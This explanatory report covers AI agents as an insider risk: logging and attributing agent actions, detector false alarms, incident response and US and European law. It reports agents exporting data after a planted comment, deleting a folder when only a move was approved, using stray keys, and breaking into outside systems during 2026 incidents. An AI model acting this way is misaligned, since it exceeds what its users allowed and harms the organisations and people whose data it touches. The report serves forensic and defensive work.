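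The sign-in, application and device logs would look the same whether the analyst asked for the export, the agent chose it as a step in some other task, or the agent followed instructions in a planted comment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the usual practice of logging an agent's requests as the user's "a black hole for accountability and forensics". Giving the agent a separate identity would add its name to the application log, but would not show which of these three led to the export.

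An agent's own record can often show whether the user asked for an action or the agent chose it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, traces each action back through the session and classifies it as instructed by the user, interpreted from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. An agent's export of a customer list to an analyst's storage, for example, was instructed if the analyst wrote "export the whole customer list to my storage", interpreted if the analyst wrote "back up anything we would miss", and started by the agent if the analyst asked only for corrected telephone numbers. A scheduled run has no prompt immediately before it, so investigators have to trace it back to whoever set the schedule.

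The record needs to include what the agent read as well as what the user typed. Otherwise, if a planted comment caused an export, the agent would appear to have started it unprompted. The model's explanations deserve less weight than this record. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording evidence about agents, treats a model's stated reasons as something to be explained, not as testimony about what caused an action.

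The security company Proofpoint sees prompts as a new kind of early warning. In its *Insider Risk in 2026*, an employee asks an assistant to summarise the company's product roadmap, pricing and main accounts, and receives a briefing without opening a document. There are no large downloads to detect, but the prompt shows what information the employee wants before any data moves. Prompts are not the only evidence, though, because the assistant still has to search and read the files, and systems that log reading as well as downloads would record that. A prompt is also better evidence of what someone requested than of why, since a marketing manager might ask for the same briefing before a planning meeting.

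### Which agents keep a usable record

Uber has published one of the most detailed accounts of collecting agents' records. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs every hour on the company's Mac computers. It reads the histories stored by the coding assistants Cursor, Cline and Claude Code and reassembles each session, including the prompts, the model's reasoning and the tool calls. It covers more than 7,200 computers and 10,000 sessions a day. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads login keys and contacts an outside website, the session record shows the mismatch. Ordinary device security software would record the file and network activity but not the request.

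Uber's analysts judged 34% of the resulting alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false. The other 17% were accurate but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers. The most common real problem was credentials that staff had accidentally shared outside the company, so the deployment provides little evidence of how well the system detects deliberate theft. In a benchmark that Li and colleagues built, the system found 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. It found only one of the five attacks that abused permissions. That category may be the closest to insider misuse, but five cases are too few for a reliable detection rate.

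Other agents leave records in different places, and some leave almost none.

| Agent | Where the prompts and actions are | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Cline, Claude Code | In a history on the user's computer | The user may be able to delete it before anyone collects it |
| Claude Cowork, directed from a phone | DTEX's monitoring software recorded the actions on the computer | It could not capture the prompts |
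| OpenClaw | In session transcripts and a history of scheduled runs | Investigators need access to the machine it runs on |
| Home-made script | Wherever its author chose to log them | There may be no record |
| Agent in a supplier's cloud | With the supplier | The company sees only what the supplier provides |

A company can instead route agents' traffic through a gateway, a central checkpoint that records what passes between agents, models and tools. Li and colleagues say this is easier to build but misses much of the context, including how the agent was configured. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, combines server logs, device logs and agents' records of prompts, plans and tool calls.

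Companies often find it difficult to reconstruct what an AI agent did. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. A company can test its own records by having each approved agent export a harmless file, then asking an administrator to find the prompt, the tool calls and the export. A feature described in a supplier's documentation may be switched off or missing from the company's subscription.

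### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 5 of a company's 10,000 employees misuse their access in a given month, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Analysts receive about 104 alerts, of which 4 are real and about 100 are for innocent employees. If the false-alarm rate rises to 2% because agents work quickly and at odd hours, the detector still finds 4 real cases, but analysts receive about 204 alerts.

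| False-alarm rate | Real cases found | Innocent employees flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| 2% | 4 | 200 | 2.0% |

At half an hour per alert, the review work rises from 52 hours to 102. Even if the detector caught all five culprits, only 5 of the 205 alerts, or 2.4%, would be real cases. When misuse is rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether a detector is usable.

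Accuracy can be a misleading measure of detection when threats are rare. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two language models on 385 artificial log entries, four of which were threats. Both models found all four, but one also wrongly flagged just over 10% of the normal entries, or roughly 40. A program that labelled every entry normal would have been 99% accurate but missed all four threats.

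Companies can use a language model to filter the alerts before people see them. In Canale's simulation of a large technology company, a model used this way removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. At those rates, about 22 of the 204 alerts would remain, including only two or three of the four culprits. The model missed even more attacks when the attacker wrote an innocent explanation in a field it would read. A thief might try the same with a file name such as "quarterly reconciliation".

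The safer arrangement in the same study sends the highest-risk alerts to analysts before the model can dismiss them. With Google's Gemini 4 handling the other alerts, the system found 61% of the simulated attacks, with about six false alarms a day. It found only 17% of attacks whose types Canale had excluded from tuning.

### Simulated insiders and real logs

Companies rarely release logs of their employees' activity, for privacy and legal reasons, so most public research uses synthetic data, usually the CERT dataset. It simulates an organisation's logins, emails, web visits and file use, and adds scripted insiders. Canale ran the same detectors on a version of CERT with about 1,000 employees and 70 insider cases, and on a real log of more than a billion logins. The real log includes attacks by a red team, a group of people who act as intruders.

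| Detector | CERT insiders found | False alarms a day | Red-team cases found in the real log | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for each account | 89% | 291 | 37% | 32,000 |
| Unusual order of events | 100% | 12,399 | 18% | 30,000 |
| Combined signs, weighted by rarity | 30% | 0.9 | 0% | About 3 |

Millions of legitimate logins in the real log also involved a person using a machine for the first time, so the red team's logins did not stand out. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the real log covers only logins, so the detectors had no other system's records to check against, and because a red team imitates intruders rather than employees. But it suggests that a detector that does well on CERT may not do well in a real company.

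Other invented data can also be harder for detectors than CERT. For *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the staff of a 20-person organisation in three industries, with some acting as malicious insiders. They scored existing detectors by F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alerts that are correct, and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The detectors averaged 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on the new data. Canale's baselines raised 291 false alarms a day on CERT, so a near-perfect score there evidently depends on the detector and the way researchers count.

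Detectors can also miss the theft of a customer list. In Canale's simulation, no system with a manageable number of alerts detected accounts reading whole database tables, because the baselines did not measure how much each account read from those tables. A separate baseline for each account, table and hour caught 29 of 39 thefts that showed up only as unusual volume. A company worried about its customer list could add such a baseline for that table first.

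Language models used to detect insiders are prone to flagging the wrong person. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested whether ten models could find the insiders in 51 days of artificial company records. In one scenario, an insider phones a colleague, Chris, and someone then signs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the sign-in, but eight still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The two that cleared him, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, detected that his normal sessions had continued on his usual devices. During a period when nobody was misbehaving, eight of the models flagged about 2% of employees and Llama 3.3 flagged 81%. Newer models may do better, and the scenario had only one invented victim. The mistake still matters for agents, because a hijacked agent also leaves suspicious activity under an innocent person's name.

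A detector's scores may reflect who employees are as well as what they do. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined a detector that gives a day a high score when a language model predicts its record poorly. The record included a profile of the employee, with their position and simulated personality traits. The detector scored an insider's days of misuse above the same person's normal days about 68% of the time. Leaving the profile out of the score raised that to 85%. An employee who is unlike their colleagues could therefore attract alerts, and Angdembay stresses that an alert is not evidence of misconduct.

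### Telling agents from people

If the software could recognise an agent's activity, it could at least compare that activity with an agent's baseline. Two studies of web traffic suggest this is possible with the right data. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) sorted visitors into particular agents, automation tools and people. Network addresses and providers alone gave 60% accuracy, browser details gave 93%, and all the data together gave nearly perfect results. *FP-Agent* (2026) found browser details less reliable, with an F1 of about 0.8, partly because three agents looked identical on a Mac. It also found that behaviour during the visit separated agents from people almost perfectly.

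Canale and Soulis found that behaviour alone was not enough to distinguish agents from other software. *FP-Agent* compared agents with people using a browser, which is an easier task. Its human participants also used their own computers, which made their browsers easier to distinguish from the agents'.

A company could collect this kind of data on its own web applications, but an ordinary sign-in log may hold little more than an account and a network address, and an agent on the analyst's laptop would share the analyst's address. Traces on the laptop can disappear quickly. Canale and Soulis could link some agents' connections to an AI provider for only one to five minutes, after which Windows no longer stored the provider's name. A check the next morning may therefore be too late to show whether an agent was running.

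### The Trellix survey

Trellix, which sells security products, surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports that detecting an insider incident took these companies about seven hours on average, and responding to it took eight more. DTEX's simulated thefts took less than half an hour, and Muneeb Akhter's deletions took 56 minutes. A response after 15 hours would mostly help a company limit further damage and work out what happened.

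The average comes from respondents' own estimates and includes only incidents that somebody noticed. It would be longer if it also counted insiders nobody has caught.

At 95% of the companies surveyed, respondents connected at least one insider incident in the previous year with an AI agent "or other autonomous system". This wording covers software other than AI agents, and a connection does not mean that the system caused the incident or that the incident was serious. Among companies with any insider incident, respondents attributed an average of 43% of incidents to carelessness or accidents, 29% to deliberate abuse by people, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

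The survey also found that 63% could not see well enough how employees use AI tools, and 79% said AI makes incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. A company that sells monitoring software benefits from both answers. But the most common barrier to detection, cited by 46%, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, which give some companies a reason to buy less of that software.

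### Surveillance and whistleblowers

Those limits protect employees' privacy. A log of opened files shows what an employee worked on, but a history of prompts may also show what they were worried about. People might ask an assistant about an illness, a pay dispute or whether their manager's instructions are legal. They may stop asking if they think their manager could read the questions.

Whistleblowers have more to fear, because collecting evidence of wrongdoing can look just like theft. An employee who suspects false invoicing might open unfamiliar files in the evening and keep copies outside the company. It would be reasonable for a detector to flag this, but the alert could reach the people the employee intends to report. It is hard to know how many reports this prevents, because there is no record of reports that were never made.

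Prompt records can also protect employees. If an analyst's agent exports the customer list without being asked, the analyst's best defence may be the prompt record showing that they requested something else. Without that record, there is only the application log, which attributes the export to the analyst.

Some systems already limit monitoring. Uber removes passwords and other secrets from stored records where it can, restricts access to security staff, and had its legal, privacy and risk teams review the system before deployment. It keeps the records for 13 months, which helps with slow investigations but is a long time to hold employees' questions. Canale and Soulis's detector reads no prompts or documents and notifies users when it finds an agent, but it cannot show who requested an export. *HBEE* (2026), a simulation of insider detection, warns that behaviour that looks suspicious may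 reflect illness, family trouble, a new role or neurodivergence. It recommends that a flag lead only to a human investigation, never to an automatic penalty.

None of these limits fully resolves the whistleblower's concern, because security staff also work for the company. A company could also seal stored prompts and open them only after an alert about a particular action, with the agreement of someone outside the employee's chain of management. It could delete prompts sooner than records of actions, forbid the use of prompts in performance reviews, and provide a reporting channel that neither agents nor monitoring software can access. Employees would need to know about these rules to be reassured by them. Those who do not trust the rules may switch to personal accounts, where the company records nothing.

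Logging every export is easier to justify than having people read every prompt, and it probably provides most of the security benefit. Sealed prompts could still be opened when an export needs explaining. Uber's method is more intrusive because software compares each session's prompts with its actions, although people see only the sessions it flags. Proofpoint's proposal to look for intent before any data moves is the hardest to reconcile with these protections, because it depends on examining the prompts of employees who have done nothing to attract attention.

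## Investigating an incident and deciding who is responsible

Once a company knows that an agent has done harm, it has to repair the damage quickly. It also has to keep the evidence of how the damage happened, which a hasty repair can destroy.

### The first hours

Suppose that on a Thursday afternoon, a project manager at an engineering firm asks an agent to tidy a shared drive. At 4.12 pm the agent deletes a folder called Harbour, which holds 14 months of drawings for a client. The firm discovers the loss within half an hour.

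1. Stop the agent. The IT team pauses the session and any scheduled runs, but it does not uninstall the program or close the manager's account with the AI service, since either could erase the history. If the agent runs on a laptop, the team disconnects the laptop from the network and leaves it switched on. Most agents need an online AI model to choose their next step, so they soon stall, though a script they have already started may keep running.
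2. Cancel its credentials. The team revokes the agent's sign-in grant, tokens and keys, including any key the agent found for itself. It first writes down each credential's identifier, because the logs may refer to it.
3. Preserve the evidence. The team copies the prompts, the agent's history, the logs and the drive in its damaged state. It switches off automatic deletion, asks the AI supplier to keep its own records, and notes who copied what and when.
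4. Restore the data. The team uses a backup that the agent could not reach and restores it to a new location, so that it does not overwrite traces on the old one.
5. Establish what the manager asked for and what the agent did. An investigator arranges the prompts, the material the agent read, the tool calls and the deletions in one timeline, and only then interviews the manager.

The order can change. If the agent is still deleting files, cancelling its credentials may be the fastest way to stop it. If customers are waiting, as they were at PocketOS, one person can restore the data while another copies the evidence. The manager should not carry out any of the steps alone, even if nobody else knows how the agent works. Collecting devices is also urgent because they can be wiped, as the laptops were in the Akhter case.

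### One deleted folder, three explanations

In every version of this story, the drive's audit log shows that the manager's account deleted Harbour at 4.12 pm. The other records could point to a mistake, carelessness or intent.

| Record | Mistake | Carelessness | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Archive the finished projects" | "Clear out the old projects" | "Delete Harbour and empty the recycle bin" |
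| Permission prompt | "Move 3 folders to the archive" | "Permanently delete Harbour", approved after one second | "Permanently delete Harbour", approved after 20 seconds |
| Tool calls | The move failed, so the agent deleted the folder | The agent deleted the folder | The agent deleted the folder |
| Manager's other activity | Reported the loss at 4.20 pm | Said nothing until asked | Copied the drawings to a private account the night before |

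The agent's record shows who chose the deletion. In the first version, the manager asked for an archive and approved a move, so "the agent did it" is true. In the second, the claim is only half true, because the agent picked the folder but the manager had an accurate warning and gave approval too quickly to have read it. In the third, the claim is false and serves only as an excuse.

Even in the third version, the prompt does not prove intent. A manager who believed the drawings had already been moved to another drive could have typed the same words. The private copy made the night before makes that explanation much less likely, but the copying would appear in the logs of the drive or laptop, not in the agent's history. An investigator therefore needs the agent's history to establish what the manager asked for and other records to establish what the manager knew.

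A devious manager might try to produce the evidence in the first column by giving a vague request to an agent that tends to delete whatever it cannot move. The firm can test this by running the same prompt 50 times on a copy of the drive. If the agent deletes the folder in only two runs, the prompt would have been an unreliable way to destroy it on purpose. If the agent deletes it in 45, the investigator should check whether the manager had tried the prompt before. The test is only suggestive, because the supplier may have changed the model since Thursday.

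### A European limit on reading prompts

An employer in Europe should check what it has told staff about monitoring before it opens anyone's prompts. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had recorded an engineer's chat messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The company had banned personal use, but the European Court of Human Rights still ruled that Romania had violated his right to private life, because its courts had not established whether the company warned him in advance that it might read his messages. They had also not properly considered whether the company could have used a less intrusive method.

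For the Harbour folder, this adds a step between preserving the prompts and reading them. The investigator confirms that staff knew the firm stores prompts and may read them, then opens only Thursday's session. If the firm never told them, it should take legal advice before reading the prompts and work from the drive's log and the agent's tool calls in the meantime.

### Conversations with AI tools as evidence

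Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo* ("ChatGPT as a witness"), reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 US legal cases in two years that used people's conversations with AI tools. One recent defendant was an insider, Patrick Yaroch, an FBI counterintelligence supervisor accused of memorising the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets from the bureau's systems and moving the money to himself. According to TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto*, he did not need to hack anything.

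Yaroch told colleagues he had acted out of frustration that the FBI was not doing enough about the accounts, but his ChatGPT history suggested other motives. On 28 May 2026 he asked how to invest or spend a million dollars, and a week later how someone with about that much could leave the United States and settle in the EU. Greig (2026), in *FBI agent pleads guilty to stealing $2.4 million in crypto*, adds that he had hundreds of thousands of dollars in debts and planned to buy a vineyard in Portugal. In November he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and money laundering, and he faces up to 20 years in prison when a judge sentences him in March. The total stolen had grown since the first charges, to more than $2.4 million in Greig's report and $2.5 million in the headline of Key (2026), *Ex-FBI agent pleads guilty in $2.5M cryptocurrency theft scheme*.

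The transfers began in December 2024, some 17 months before the first of those questions, so the conversations are better evidence of what Yaroch planned to do with the money than of why he first took it. Prosecutors did not depend on them, because Yaroch had confessed to a former colleague in July and investigators found a Portuguese power of attorney in his house. A prompt to an AI agent can be much stronger evidence than these conversations, because it may be the instruction that caused the harm.

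Courts disagree about when such conversations are confidential. In US law, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither protected 31 documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to outline his defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose the conversations, and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude.

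*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four civil courts have protected AI conversations as work product, two of them in employment disputes. The courts held that a person loses this protection by showing the material to an opponent or making an opponent much more likely to get it, and that typing it into an AI tool does neither. In one case, a New York judge cancelled a demand that OpenAI hand over a man's entire ChatGPT account.

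Law firms interpret the conflict differently. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) says the Texas decision expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning. Lee and colleagues attribute the different results mostly to different facts, and their firm, Jones Walker, stresses that Heppner used a consumer product without a lawyer's direction. The facts do differ, but the judges also reasoned differently. Rakoff found that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality from Claude, whereas the New York judge called it "entirely reasonable" to expect some. These are all trial-court decisions, which do not bind other courts.

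None of this is likely to protect the project manager's instructions to the agent on Thursday, because the manager was tidying a drive, not preparing for a lawsuit. If the manager goes home and asks a personal chatbot how to defend a claim over the folder, a civil court might protect that conversation, but a criminal court that followed Rakoff would not. The firm's investigators should also be careful about what they put into AI tools. Rakoff suggested that his conclusion might have been different if a lawyer had directed the use of the tool. In one of the employment cases, the court barred putting confidential material into consumer AI tools unless the contract forbids the provider to train on the material or disclose it.

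### What US computer-crime law covers

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or who exceed the access they have. Insiders usually have authorisation, so cases against them often depend on what "exceed" means.

The Supreme Court narrowed that meaning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The court ruled that a person exceeds authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that using permitted information for an improper purpose does not exceed authorised access under this rule. The majority worried that a broader reading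 would make criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer.

A sales analyst who is allowed to read all 40,000 customer records therefore probably does not break this part of the CFAA by exporting them for a competitor, with or without an agent. The analyst could break it by telling an agent to open payroll files that the analyst is not allowed to see. But if the agent finds a stray key and opens those files unasked, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the analyst acted intentionally. *Van Buren* also left open whether a technical barrier is needed to make files "off limits" or whether a written policy is enough.

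Other laws cover much of what the ruling left out. Taking a valuable customer list may be theft of trade secrets, and an employer can sue for breach of contract or breach of the duty of loyalty. Yaroch admitted wire fraud and money laundering, neither of which requires proof that he exceeded his access.

Deletion can fall under a different part of the CFAA, which punishes anyone who knowingly sends a command and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had deleted company files and disabled backups before he resigned, even though his job gave him access to them. The manager who deliberately destroyed Harbour could face the same charge, but the careless manager probably could not, because the offence requires intent to cause damage.

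### Whether an employee's permission covers an agent

The closest ruling from 2026 concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet, which has an AI agent that can buy things on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop, even though users had given it permission.

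An appeals court reversed the order in August. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that the agent is "a tool, not a person" under the CFAA, and that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, but did not themselves enter Amazon's systems. Smith also warned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. In September the court refused another request from Amazon to block the agent (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

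By the same reasoning, an employee who sends an agent into the company's database is the one accessing it. The agent could then read whatever the employee is allowed to read without anyone breaking the hacking law, and the employee could not avoid responsibility by calling the agent a separate intruder. But this is an inference from a dispute between a shop and a software company. Smith limited the decision to its facts and to the word "access", and said that Perplexity might still be liable in other ways.

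The panel also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the district court had distinguished the user's consent from the system owner's permission, and the appeal left that distinction unresolved. An employer owns the system and also decides what its staff may do, so it can remove much of the doubt by stating which systems employees may open to agents. It can then discipline anyone who breaks the rule, even if they committed no crime. A technical block would make the limit even clearer under *Van Buren*.

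### Employee, employer or supplier

The argument for holding the employee responsible is that they chose to use the agent, wrote the request and approved the actions. This is convincing when the employee meant harm or ignored a clear warning, but much weaker for the manager who asked for an archive and approved a move, because nothing on the screen would have revealed the deletion in time.

The employer decided what the agent's account could delete and whether a separate backup existed. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for what employees do in the course of their jobs, so the client who lost the drawings can seek compensation from the firm regardless of who inside it was at fault. Blaming the software is unlikely to help the firm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the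 suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Much of the pressure within companies falls on the security chief. In the Trellix survey that Pogorelec covers, 92% of security chiefs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown in the past year, and 69% worried about their own liability. Trellix sells to security chiefs, so it has a commercial interest in their concern. If a department insisted on broad permissions against the security chief's advice, holding the chief responsible would do little to change the department's next decision.

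The supplier is the only one of the three that can change how the model behaves, and one correction could protect thousands of customers. If an agent deletes a folder after its user approved only a move, the supplier bears considerable responsibility, though less if the customer gave the agent a token that can delete everything. The supplier's contract may limit the damages the customer can recover.

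For the Harbour folder, it would be fair for the firm to compensate the client in all three versions, because it could have kept a separate backup at modest cost. In the first version, the firm could seek part of the compensation from the supplier. In the second, it could discipline the manager. In the third, it could also recover what it can from the manager and go to the police.

The 2026 intrusions by AI companies' own agents have made supplier liability a political question. At a Senate hearing in September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that the reports on OpenAI's incident would read like a criminal indictment if readers replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and explains why charges would be difficult. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made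 the access unauthorised, and nobody at the companies told the agents to break into those victims' systems. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he would not rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in its current form.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, replied that only the first company could plead ignorance, since after several incidents every developer knows what its agents can do. Incidents have also happened outside hacking tests. Pogorelec describes an agent that got into non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal in June while researching public spending on medicines.

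Kajunju's argument seems stronger for civil claims than for criminal ones. Knowing that agents sometimes break into systems makes a failure to take precautions hard to excuse, but it is not the same as knowing that an agent is breaking into one now. Johnson reports that others would rather have the Federal Trade Commission treat such intrusions as an unfair business practice, or have Congress pass a new law. One proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

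### Punishing mistakes or rewarding reports

A company that dismisses people for accidents with agents may make the rest more careful. It also gives them a reason to keep quiet. An employee who cares only about the penalty will report a mistake if:

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty after concealment

If a company penalises reported and concealed mistakes equally, employees do better to stay silent whenever they might escape notice. If it discovers 30% of concealed mistakes, the penalty for a reported mistake must be less than 30% of the penalty for a concealed one to make reporting the better choice. Better logs make discovery more likely, and so does a colleague who needs a missing folder. This calculation ignores conscience, which most people have, but what happened to colleagues who reported or hid mistakes will still influence them.

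Nobody seems to have compared the two policies for accidents with AI agents, so the best evidence comes from other fields. In 2001, Denmark gave air traffic controllers immunity for most incidents that they reported promptly. Peter Nørbjerg, writing from inside the Danish air traffic service, reports that the scheme received more than 900 reports in its first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so immunity cannot explain the whole increase. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that hospital units with better leadership and working relationships recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss them. A company that adopts the gentler policy should therefore expect to record more incidents, and should not take the increase as a sign of failure.

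The Danish scheme excluded gross negligence from its amnesty, and an employer could likewise exclude deliberate harm, concealment and repeated disregard of warnings. The sensible response to the manager who reported the loss of Harbour at 4.20 pm is to thank them and fix the agent's permissions. An early report can also save the data. A 48-hour delay before deletion, like Railway's, leaves time to recover it if the manager reports the loss on Thursday afternoon, but not if the loss is only discovered on Monday.
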